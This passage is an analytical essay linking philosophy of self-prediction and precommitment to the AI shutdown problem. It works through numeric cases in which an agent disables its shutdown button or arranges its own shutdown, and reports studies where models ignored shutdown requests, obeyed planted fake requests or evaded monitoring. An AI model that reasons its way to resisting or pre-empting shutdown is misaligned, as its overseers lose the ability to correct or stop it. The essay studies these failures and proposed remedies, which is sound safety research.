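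No published study seems to have asked models what they would do when told to stop and then compared their answers with what they did. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured only what models did, by inserting shutdown requests into recorded tasks and observing how seven models responded.

The nearest thing to a comparison between models' predictions and their decisions is a test of promises to follow rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked three models whether they would comply, then put them under pressure to break the rules. All three promised strong compliance in every run. GLM then broke the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. The promises were usually accurate, but because they were the same in every run, an operator couldn't use them to tell which runs would go wrong. The researchers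 suggest that a more specific question, such as asking the model to recall the policy for a particular scenario, might have revealed more, but they didn't try one.

Researchers could easily build a shutdown version of this test from recorded tasks. They could cut off a recording at some point, ask one copy of the model whether it would obey a request to stop there, and send the request to another copy. They would also need to ask what AI agents in general would do, to find out whether the model knew anything specific to itself. Judging by Blandfort and Pawar's results, most models would probably say that they would stop, and would overestimate how reliably they do.

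Such a mistake could affect how an agent plans. In the earlier shutdown button example, only the agent that expected to obey had a reason to disable the button. An agent that wrongly expected to obey would have the same reason, so it would disable the button even though it would have ignored it if pressed.

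## Should an agent treat its own later decisions as facts to plan around?

Even Levi lets an agent assign probabilities to its later choices, but that doesn't settle how the agent should use them. Someone who expects to drink too much at a wedding could treat that expectation as a reason to stay home, or she could go and not drink too much.

White argues in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* that a prediction about a later choice can be a reason to act differently now, provided you can't settle that choice by deciding now. Much of the debate is therefore about which later choices a present decision can change.

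### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose an editor asks a professor to review a friend's new book. The professor could write an excellent review, bringing out merits that other reviewers would miss. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, and the book will get no review. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it. Holly Smith published the original version of this case in 1978. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, stresses that the professor's procrastination is a vice and not a compulsion, so he is able to write the review even though he won't.

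Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth −5. If the chance that he would write it is *p*, accepting is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5. Accepting is better than declining only if *p* is above two thirds. If he finishes three reviews in ten, accepting is worth −0.5 and he should decline.

Philosophers usually simplify the case by assuming that he certainly wouldn't write the review. According to actualism, he should choose the option with the best result given what he would later do, so he should decline. According to possibilism, he should choose the option that is part of the best course of action he could carry out over the rest of his life, so he should accept. The two sides disagree about whether the fact that he wouldn't write the review affects what he ought to do now. They can still agree about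 what he is able to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, imagine Alice, whose former partner has invited her to a wedding. It would be best if she went and stayed sober. But if she goes, she will get drunk, and in one version she will drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilism still implies that she ought to accept. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation: given that she won't stay sober, she ought to decline.

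Critics add that a friend who knew the professor well would advise him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answered that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. Feldman's answer may explain what the friend should say, but it doesn't help the professor advise himself. He needs an answer he can both believe and act on, and only the conditional obligation gives him one.

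The main objection to actualism is that it lets people use their own faults as excuses. Baker describes Sarah, who can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever. She is free to hold on, but there is a spider on the lever, and she would give up and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half of her colleagues will survive. According to actualism, she should sound the alarm. Baker objects that Sarah can't justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

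Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will give it only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilism permits him to play the games, because playing and then giving is one of the best things he *could* do. But if he plays, he will spend the money on more games.

Baker thinks both views have absurd consequences because ordinary morality includes three claims that conflict in these cases:

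- If a fault of yours would lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have decisive moral reason to avoid that situation, so long as you sacrifice nothing more important.
- If you have decisive moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
- You can't justify an act that would otherwise be wrong by saying that you would freely do something worse instead.

Possibilists in effect reject the first claim and actualists the third.

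### What the professor can settle today

The professor's case depends on why he wouldn't write the review. A third view, securitism, takes this reason into account. It says an agent should choose the best course of action it can secure now, meaning one it would carry out if it now formed the right intentions. If a firm decision today would get the review written, the professor ought to accept and write it, even if he doesn't care enough to make that decision. If no decision he made today would last long enough for him to write it, he ought to decline.

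The same distinction applies to probabilities. Suppose he would have a 30% chance of writing the review if he accepted without a plan, but an 80% chance if he set aside two mornings for it and told his friend when to expect it. Accepting with the plan is worth 15 × 0.8 − 5 = 7, which is better than declining. He can't use the 30% figure as a reason to decline, because it applies only if he doesn't make the plan, and he can decide now to make it.

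*Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2015), a blog post, defends a version of actualism on similar grounds. It argues that an agent should treat as fixed whatever its present deliberation can't affect, whether that is someone else's behaviour or its own, and calls doing otherwise "magical thinking". The post also expresses doubt that people are often so powerless over their later conduct, and suggests that the weak-willed usually fail to form a committed intention. That seems optimistic, since many people who try to stop smoking are fully committed on the day they stop, and the woman who wanted to run a marathon had kept only 30% of her resolutions.

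Securitism has the strange consequence that an agent's obligation can change even though she has done nothing wrong in the meantime. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate this with another version of Alice's case. If she goes to the wedding, she will get drunk, which is worth −20. If she stays at home, she could work on a paper, worth 15, or play video games, worth 5. Whatever she decides today, she will play games if she stays at home. The best course she can secure today is therefore to decline the invitation and play games, so securitism implies that she ought to play games that evening. But when the evening comes, she will be able to choose to work, so she ought to work. Cohen and Timmerman add that if she were fully rational and foresaw this change, she couldn't decide today to play games.

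They propose a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". Alice is morally obligated to go and stay sober, as possibilism holds. But given what she can control now, she has most practical reason to decline. This means rejecting Baker's second claim, since Alice has most reason to do something morally wrong.

That sounds odd, but it fits how people would react to the professor. His friend could fairly complain that he turned down the review only because he is lazy. The professor could admit this and still be right to turn it down. The hybrid view also makes Alice's evening less puzzling. When she decides about the invitation, she can treat playing video games as something she expects to do, not something she ought to do.

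### Managing a fault or exploiting it

Even if an agent may plan around its own faults, some ways of doing so look like excuses. White imagines a friend who has come into some money and says that he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that he shouldn't, but says he is only making a prediction. He seems to be avoiding responsibility for something he can decide.

Marušić thinks that people do this whenever they predict a choice that is up to them instead of making it. White disagrees. Someone who expects to be cruel to her mother on the phone thinks she can't settle now how she will speak later, but she can still accept that she would be responsible for what she said. She also doesn't have to give up whenever she expects to fail. A man who has committed a serious crime may think that if he goes into the police station, he will probably leave without confessing. But confessing may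 matter so much that he should still go in.

White's main example of an excuse is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told him something embarrassing, and he expects to let it slip eventually. He could impress some popular people by telling them now, so he reasons that he might as well. With invented numbers, suppose that keeping the secret for good is worth 10, betraying his friend is worth −5, and impressing people adds 2. If there is a 90% chance that he will tell someone eventually, then:

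- trying to keep the secret: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5
- telling it now: −5 + 2 = −3

An ordinary expected-value calculation therefore favours telling. White thinks this is wrong because Pierre is taking advantage of his own disloyalty. The main thing wrong with telling later is the betrayal, and telling now does not prevent it.

White proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint" to exclude such reasoning. It applies when the best course of action is A, the second best is B, and the worst, C, is to start on A and fail. A reason for preferring B to C doesn't count if it is also a reason for preferring B to A. The daughter emails her mother instead of phoning to avoid hurting her, and a kind phone call would avoid that too, so her reason counts. Pierre's wish to impress people favours telling now over telling later, but it also favours telling now over never telling, so it doesn't count. Without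 that reason, telling now is worth −5, and he should try to keep the secret. He could still tell it now for a different reason, for example if he otherwise expected to blurt it out when it would do his friend more harm.

The constraint is persuasive in Pierre's case but may be too strict in others. Suppose 2 of the 5 points the professor gets from declining come from paid work he can take only if he declines. The pay is also a reason to prefer declining to writing the review, so White's rule excludes it. Declining then counts for only 3, and he should accept if 15*p* − 5 is more than 3, so *p* must be above about 53% instead of 67%. If *p* is 60%, under the rule he should ignore the pay and accept. But he doesn't seem to be exploiting his laziness if he considers what else he could do with a week he may well waste.

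White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking. She keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again, and having the packet would then save her $10. Keeping it is compatible with giving up, so the constraint allows it, but it makes giving up harder. An expected-value calculation may be enough to show her mistake. If throwing the packet away raised her chance of giving up by one percentage point, and giving up were worth $10,000 to her, throwing it away would gain her an expected $100. White suspects that she should also give priority to acts that help her keep her resolution, whatever the calculation shows.

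### Ulysses at the mast

Throwing away the cigarettes is a mild form of precommitment, an act that removes or penalises a later option. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would lure him to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he tried to get free. An AI agent also precommits if it disables its shutdown button so that it can't later comply with a shutdown command.

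Ulysses expects his preferences to change when he hears the song. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an everyday cause of such changes is that people and other animals value a reward much more when it will arrive soon. Suppose a person values a reward at its dollar amount divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. She can have either $50 in 10 days or $100 in 13 days. Today the rewards are worth 50/11 = 4.5 and 100/14 = 7.1 to her, so she plans to wait for the $100. On day 10 they are worth 50 and 100/4 = 25, so she takes the $50.

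Theorists of choice over time distinguish two ways of dealing with this. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point, rules out any plan she wouldn't carry out, and picks the best of the rest. Soares and colleagues use this method, called backward induction, in their shutdown model. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even if she would later prefer something else.

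Suppose that getting home after hearing the song is worth 10 to Ulysses, being tied up costs him 1, getting home with wax in his ears is worth 6, and being shipwrecked is worth −100. If he is sure that he would give in:

| | What he expects to happen | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Listen untied | He steers towards the Sirens | −100 |
| Block his ears | He gets home without hearing the song | 6 |
| Listen tied to the mast | He hears the song and gets home | 9 |

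A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses would listen untied, sail on and get 10, if he could stick to that plan. If he listens untied because he wrongly believes he is resolute, he gets −100.

If he has some chance *p* of resisting, listening untied is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 9 only if *p* is above 99.1%. In general, precommitment is worthwhile when it lowers the payoff by less than the chance of giving in multiplied by the loss from giving in. Here the ropes lower his payoff by 1 and the loss from giving in is 110, so Ulysses should use the ropes even if his chance of giving in is only 1%. If the loss were only 5, the ropes would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 20%.

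Most people use weaker devices than ropes. Someone who plans to save for retirement but always spends the money can join a scheme that takes the savings from her pay and requires a month's notice to stop. If she hates breaking promises, she can also promise a friend that she will save.

Sophisticated choice resembles actualism, since both take the agent's later behaviour as given. Resolute choice resembles possibilism because both start from the best overall course of action. But a resolute agent follows that course to the end, whereas possibilism implies that the professor should accept the review even though he will never write it.

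Both policies have drawbacks. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a sophisticated chooser will give in to temptation if she has no way to bind herself in advance. A strictly resolute chooser is more like a machine locked into a plan, with too little say over what she does when the time comes. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) adds that someone who only manages her later selves treats them as things to handle or train rather than as partners to reason with. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, favours an intermediate policy called wise choice. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, a wise one doesn't assume that what is rational at a later stage depends only on what lies ahead from there.

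### The toxin puzzle

Ulysses worries that he will become unreasonable, but the agent in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 has trouble because it expects to be reasonable. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will reach your account in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

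Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, so the money looks easy to win. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that it isn't:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink it, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
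3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

A precommitment would solve the problem. Suppose avoiding the illness is worth $1,000 to you. If you signed a contract tonight to pay someone $2,000 unless you drank the toxin, you would have a reason to drink it, so you could intend to. Kavka's rules forbid such contracts and hiring a hypnotist, so a sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink, and she gets nothing.

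David Gauthier argued that you should drink the toxin, and that because you can see this tonight, you can intend to drink it. He thought you should compare whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $999,000 to you, while not intending to is worth nothing. Forming the intention and then changing your mind would be worth more, but Gauthier replied that nobody can plan to do that, because if you expect to change your mind, you don't really intend to drink.

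Gauthier didn't think people should keep to every plan. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises his 1994 view, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. Suppose you threaten to sue a neighbour and he ignores you. If you expect suing to leave you worse off than if you had never made the threat, suing is irrational on this view. Drinking the toxin passes the test, because someone who wins the million and drinks is much better off than if she had never intended to drink.

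Levy objects that a good course of action can include an irrational step. He argues that since Gauthier judges the whole course by its results, he should judge drinking the toxin the same way, and drinking it only causes a day of pain. Levy agrees that it would be rational to form the intention if you could, but denies that this makes carrying it out rational.

Michael Bratman's response keeps some of the benefits of resolution without requiring you to drink. He thinks planning is so useful that people should normally keep to their plans, and that they should consider how they will feel about their choices afterwards. In the version in the MIT notes, a resolution must meet two conditions: you would be glad at the end if you kept to it, and you would regret it if you didn't. A plan to save for retirement meets both, so someone who has made one should go on saving even when she would rather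 spend the money. The plan to drink the toxin doesn't, because if you refused to drink, you would finish the day healthy and a million dollars richer, and you would not regret it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this appeal to later regret a particularly compelling answer to the puzzle.

Bratman's answer seems better than Gauthier's. It explains how a resolution can give the saver a new reason to act, and it doesn't require anyone to suffer for nothing. It also fits the way people predict their own decisions. The saver can expect to keep to her plan partly because she knows she would regret abandoning it, but you have no such basis for expecting to drink the toxin.

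A drawback of Bratman's view is that people who accept it don't get the million, while people who sincerely accept Gauthier's can. Defenders of taking one box in Newcomb's problem similarly point out that one-boxers end up richer. Levy replies that Gauthier's theory isn't true just because believing it would be profitable.

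## Does an agent that foresees its own compliance still accept shutdown?

An AI agent that expects to obey a shutdown request can act in advance to prevent its later self from receiving one. Suppose an agent values finishing its job at 10 and being shut down before it finishes at 0. The probability that its overseer will request a shutdown is 0.3. Before starting, the agent can make requests impossible by disabling the shutdown button, which reduces the value of its outcome by 1. Its designers have made it obedient by building it to value stopping above any other action once a request arrives.

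| | Leave the button alone | Prevent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent expects to comply | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Agent expects to ignore requests | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

As in the earlier example, an agent that maximises expected utility disables the button if it expects to comply and leaves it alone if it doesn't. The agent needn't be confident that it would comply. If its credence that it would comply is *c*, leaving the button alone is worth 10 − 3*c*, so it disables the button whenever *c* is above one third.

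### Why the crowding-out thesis doesn't help

An agent can respect the crowding-out thesis and still disable the button. To work out that leaving the button alone is worth 7, the agent needs a probability that it would later comply. The thesis allows this because it only rules out credences about the choice the agent is making now, which is whether to disable the button. The calculation doesn't use any credence about that choice.

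A stricter rule, like Marušić's, wouldn't help either. Under that rule, the agent would ask what it should do if a shutdown request came, rather than predict whether it would comply. Its designers built it to answer "stop", so it would again value stopping at 0.

An agent that never thought even one step ahead would have no reason to disable the shutdown button. But in *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley finds it hard to see how such an agent could be useful. The thesis applies once a shutdown request arrives, but an agent that has disabled the button never receives one.

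### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The designers could make shutdown more attractive. If being shut down after a request is worth *s*, leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3*s*. The agent then prevents requests only if *s* is below about 6.7. But if *s* is too high, the agent will try to cause a request. Suppose it can do so for certain, which also reduces the value by 1. Causing a request is then worth *s* − 1 and is the best option once *s* is above about 11.4.

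Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist whenever the agent can give up utility to make a press more or less likely. They consider the upper threshold potentially very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers would press it. The less utility the agent must give up to interfere, the narrower the safe range becomes. If it doesn't have to give up any, only *s* = 10 works.

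Even that value can become wrong as the agent's prospects change. If the agent finds a better tool that makes finishing worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, but preventing requests is worth 19.

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the compensation automatically. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as combining two utility functions with a switch between them. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause or prevent its use. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction if someone presses the button:

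correction for an action = (expected value of the job if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutdown if somebody does)

If the agent leaves the button alone, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving it alone is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10, and preventing requests is still worth 9. After a request, the correction is the same whether or not the agent obeys, so adding it doesn't weaken the agent's reason to stop.

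This agent can know that there is a 30% chance someone will press the shutdown button and that it would comply. But Soares and colleagues prove that until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that cares only about its job and believes nobody will press it. This behavior causes two problems.

One problem is that the agent won't give up any utility to make shutdown work properly. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would lower its utility by 0.01. If they kept running after a shutdown, the result would be worth −1,000. The correction would then rise to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which cancels the harm exactly. The agent gets 10 if it leaves out the stop function and 9.99 if it includes it, so it leaves it out. The design therefore fails the requirement that an agent build only systems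 that also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix, because the correction that cancels the harm also makes the agent indifferent to the button.

The other problem is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose the job is equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 or 0, so it is still worth 10 on average. The agent can give up 1 unit of value to build a device that presses the button if the job turns out to be worthless. If the button then stays unpressed, the job must be worth 20, so the agent values building the device at 19. Soares and colleagues, who use a similar example with a coin toss and a mechanical arm, compare this to the "managing the news" that critics find in evidential decision theory. They suggest that reasoning about an action's effects instead might solve this problem.

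### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley proves similar results for a wider class. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent predicts its next choice and plans around it, that it wants better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and that it has no aversion to the act of interfering with the shutdown button. In the simplest case, where the agent loses nothing by interfering, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and try to get it pressed if it prefers to be shut down.

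Thornley shows that a useful agent with complete preferences is likely to have a preference about shutdown. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is exactly indifferent, a slight improvement to either prospect gives it a preference. For example, suppose a research agent might discover 0 to 5 facts before an early shutdown, or 0 to 5 facts over a longer run, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, so in at least 30 it has a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

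An agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose the research agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and thinks that finding 50 today and then being shut down is just as good as finding 50 today and none tomorrow. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find 101 tomorrow.

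In the job example, suppose the agent multiplies the value of anything later by *d*, and disabling the button loses it 1 unit of value now. Leaving the button alone is worth 7*d* and disabling it is worth 10*d* − 1, so the agent leaves it alone only if *d* is below one third. But an agent that impatient would take 4 now over 10 later, so it would be a poor choice for any long project.

Designers could also train the agent to dislike interfering. A penalty of more than 2 would be enough in the original example. But if the job were worth 100, leaving the button alone would be worth 70, and disabling it would be worth 94 even with a penalty of 5. Thornley adds that the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers punished, and nobody currently understands AI systems well enough to check.

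*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from results like these that regulators should rely on safeguards outside the agent, such as limits on what it has permission to do. In the example, such safeguards work if they raise the cost of interference above 3, or above 30 for the job worth 100.

Another approach is to rank safety strictly above the job, so that the agent considers the job only when its options are equally safe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a set of values that includes leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. Disabling the button then ranks below leaving it alone, however much the job is worth. But strict rankings can lead to extreme behaviour. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

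### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley's remedy is to give up completeness, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends. His agent has preferences only between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time. It chooses at random between histories in which shutdown comes at different times.

Thornley's agent has no preference between histories of different lengths, and no improvement to either one, however large, gives it a preference. This differs from indifference. Someone who can't decide whether she would rather be a surgeon or a pianist probably still couldn't decide if the surgeon's job paid $100 more. If she were exactly indifferent, the $100 would settle it.

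In practice, an agent is rarely certain how long it will run. The proposal therefore needs a further assumption, that an agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. The agent can then compare its actions separately for each length. Suppose that neither action makes shutdown certain or impossible:

| | If shut down early | If it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
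| Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 |
| Try to prevent requests | −1 | 9 |

The agent leaves the button alone because doing so is better in both columns. It can know that interfering would greatly reduce its chance of being shut down, but this does not affect its choice.

Sometimes one action is better in one column and worse in the other. A fuller version of the proposal handles this by giving each length a fixed weight, so the agent behaves as if nothing it does can affect when shutdown comes. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and interfering is worth 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 9 = 6, so the agent leaves it alone.

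Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which simple agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to lengthen the game. The agents learn to choose at random between short and long games. They would still do this however many more coins the long game offered, so the loss in performance has no limit.

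Thornley could reply that ignoring these effects is what keeps the agent from interfering. But the agent ignores them in other decisions too. Suppose breaking a rule adds 1 to both columns but raises the agent's chance of early shutdown to 0.99. The columns become 1 and 11, so the agent breaks the rule, although its real expected value falls from 7 to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. This may be tolerable, because the overseer can shut the agent down and retrain it.

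The case is more awkward if running to the end after interfering would be evidence that the agent is unusually capable. If the job would then be worth 12, interfering is worth −1 in one column and 11 in the other. With the same weights as before, the weighted average is 7.4, and the agent interferes. A defender can reply that running to the end after leaving the button alone would also be good news, because it would suggest that the overseer was satisfied. Which effect is larger depends on what the agent already believes about itself and its overseer.

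### Acting as if it would refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's agents can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Hudson instead changes an agent's goal so that it accepts "updates", which include shutdown as well as changes to the goal. The method has three main steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update. It now has no reason to pay to prevent requests.
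2. Score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

With a bonus of 0.1, the example becomes:

| | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept | 7 | 10.1 |
| Prevent requests and refuse | 9 | 9 |
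| Prevent requests and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. Accepting no longer makes the job look less valuable, because the job's score comes from the case in which the agent refuses shutdown.

The new goal also makes the agent care only about its immediate score, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The agent therefore can't raise the score by tampering with its goal or beliefs afterwards. Long-term consequences still affect the score because they are part of the estimate that sets it.

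Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't place value on the agent's having that goal. The new goal leads to the same actions as the old one, apart from accepting updates, so the agent performs just as well until an update arrives. The method also avoids the problem with the device that presses the button after bad luck. An agent that would refuse every request gains nothing by arranging one, so building the device is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the agent doesn't build it.

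The basic method doesn't solve the problem with the construction machinery, because an agent that assumes it would refuse every shutdown has no reason to spend resources on machines that stop. Hudson's extension penalises the agent for creating systems that don't accept updates, but it assumes the designers can identify every action that would create one. The method also offers no protection when the agent can prevent requests without lowering its score, since it then has no reason to prefer leaving them alone. Hudson therefore wants any interference with the update system to lower the agent's score at least a little.

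In one of Hudson's experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a tile that might trigger a shutdown, but it could first take a detour to press a button that disabled the tile. Agents trained with the new goal usually went straight across and accepted shutdown. Agents trained in other ways almost never did, including those that could not refuse shutdown, which resemble the agent that foresees its own compliance. Hudson also reports that describing the new goal in a prompt made language models much less likely to evade monitoring.

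### Can an agent that knows itself suppose that it will refuse?

Hudson's agent can be certain that it will accept an update, yet it evaluates every action as if it would refuse. These are consistent because the agent only supposes that it would refuse, without believing it. A chess player who knows she won't give away her queen can still work out what would happen if she did.

Whether the agent can do the same depends on how it works out the consequences. Jeffrey's formula and proof searches can both fail for an action the agent is certain it won't take, as in the five-and-ten problem. But Hudson's model specifies what each action would lead to, including actions the agent never takes, so the value of refusing is well defined. An agent that has to learn these values has a harder task, because it never refuses and so never sees what refusing leads to.

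Mistakes about refusal don't affect whether the agent accepts, because the same estimate appears in the scores for accepting and refusing. But they can affect whether it interferes with the button. If the agent thinks there is a probability *r* that a refusal would fail, leaving the button alone and refusing is worth 10 − 3*r*. Once *r* is above one third, preventing requests looks better, and the agent disables the button. The designers must therefore make the agent confident that refusing would work, as well as telling it to imagine refusing. The most direct way is to give it a real power to refuse and rely on the bonus to keep it from using that power.

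The supposition can also lead to bad plans. Suppose a riskier job is worth 12 if the agent finishes it but −20 if a shutdown interrupts it. The agent values it at 12 and chooses it over the original job. But the agent will accept a shutdown request if one comes, so the riskier job is really worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−20) = 2.4, while the original is worth 7. Possibilism likewise implies that Professor Procrastinate should accept the book review. Hudson's performance guarantee doesn't rule out such plans, because it covers only the period before the first update.

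Hudson suggests that designers can prevent harmful interruptions by choosing a suitable original goal. That goal would have to penalise leaving the job in a state where stopping would be dangerous. A penalty for damage after a shutdown would have no effect, because the agent evaluates its plans as if no shutdown will happen.

The supposition is therefore coherent, but it stops the agent from using an accurate forecast of its own compliance even when that forecast would be useful. Utility indifference has the same drawback. An agent can safely ignore the forecast when deciding whether to disable the button, but it needs the forecast to decide which jobs to leave half-finished.

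### Is this the right problem?

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's theorems are about the wrong preferences, because Thornley's model describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a conditional preference for dropping it if someone asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue its job but also prefer to stop if its overseer asks.

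However, conditional obedience doesn't solve the problem on its own. The agent in the example would also obey if the button were pressed, and because it knows this, it disables the button in advance.

Thorstad's other, more helpful point is that a shutdown request is evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that hears one should become less confident that continuing is a good idea. This can matter even before a request arrives. Suppose continuing would be worth *v* instead of 10 in the cases where the overseer would request shutdown. Preventing requests is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*v* − 1, or 6 + 0.3*v*, and leaving the button alone is still worth 7. The agent interferes only if *v* is above about 3.3. If requests usually prevent disasters and *v* is −20, preventing them is worth 0. The off-switch game, a model of an agent that is unsure what people want, relies on the same idea.

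This works only if the agent cares about the harm that the overseer is trying to prevent. If its goal is wrong, it may learn from a request only that the overseer disagrees with it, and *v* stays at 10. Thorstad replies that Thornley's argument must then assume that agents will have little concern for people's preferences, even when people state them emphatically. Showing that an agent won't *always* do what people want doesn't show that it will have so little concern for their preferences. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner but still won't eat them.

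Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, whatever that goal implies in new situations. For any goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, one can construct many others that fit the training equally well and favour continuing to run, so the agent probably continues. Thorstad answers that AI systems generalise from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

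These objections are good reasons not to treat the theorems as evidence that AI agents will resist shutdown during a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's main concern. But the agent in the example only has to think that its job is worth finishing in some cases where its overseer would stop it. An agent with mostly good goals could think this without being hostile or indifferent to people in general.

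### How often do current models comply?

Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six shutdown requests. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. On the two sets of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of those sets.

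Rates were generally higher when models could not check who had sent the request. On the set of tasks where Qwen did worst, its rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some of the increase may reflect reasonable caution, because an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers planted fake requests in the data that models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one.

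Clear instructions also make models much more likely to allow shutdown. Thorstad reports that in earlier tests by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models failed to comply with shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated noncompliance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

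Biyani and colleagues measured what models do after a request arrives, so a high compliance rate doesn't show whether they would act beforehand to prevent one. An expected-utility maximiser that knew it complied 96.4% of the time, the average rate on the harder software tasks, would value leaving the button alone at 10 − 3 × 0.964, or about 7.1, and would still disable the button. To find out whether real models plan this way, researchers would have to give them a chance to interfere before anyone asks them to stop, and check whether models that expect to comply are more likely to interfere.

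## Should an agent defer to an overseer who can predict it?

An agent has less reason to disable its shutdown button if it thinks its overseer usually has good reasons for pressing it. Whether the overseer does depends on whether it knows better than the agent what the agent *should* do, which is different from knowing better what the agent *will* do. A doctor may know which medicine a patient should take without knowing whether the patient will take it. An engineer who runs a copy of an agent may see that it will delete a database without knowing whether the database is worth keeping.

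The doctor's knowledge gives the patient an ordinary reason to defer, because the patient will probably make better decisions by deferring. The engineer's knowledge doesn't give the agent that reason, but it can give the agent another kind if the engineer treats agents differently depending on what she expects them to do.

### Why an unsure agent waits

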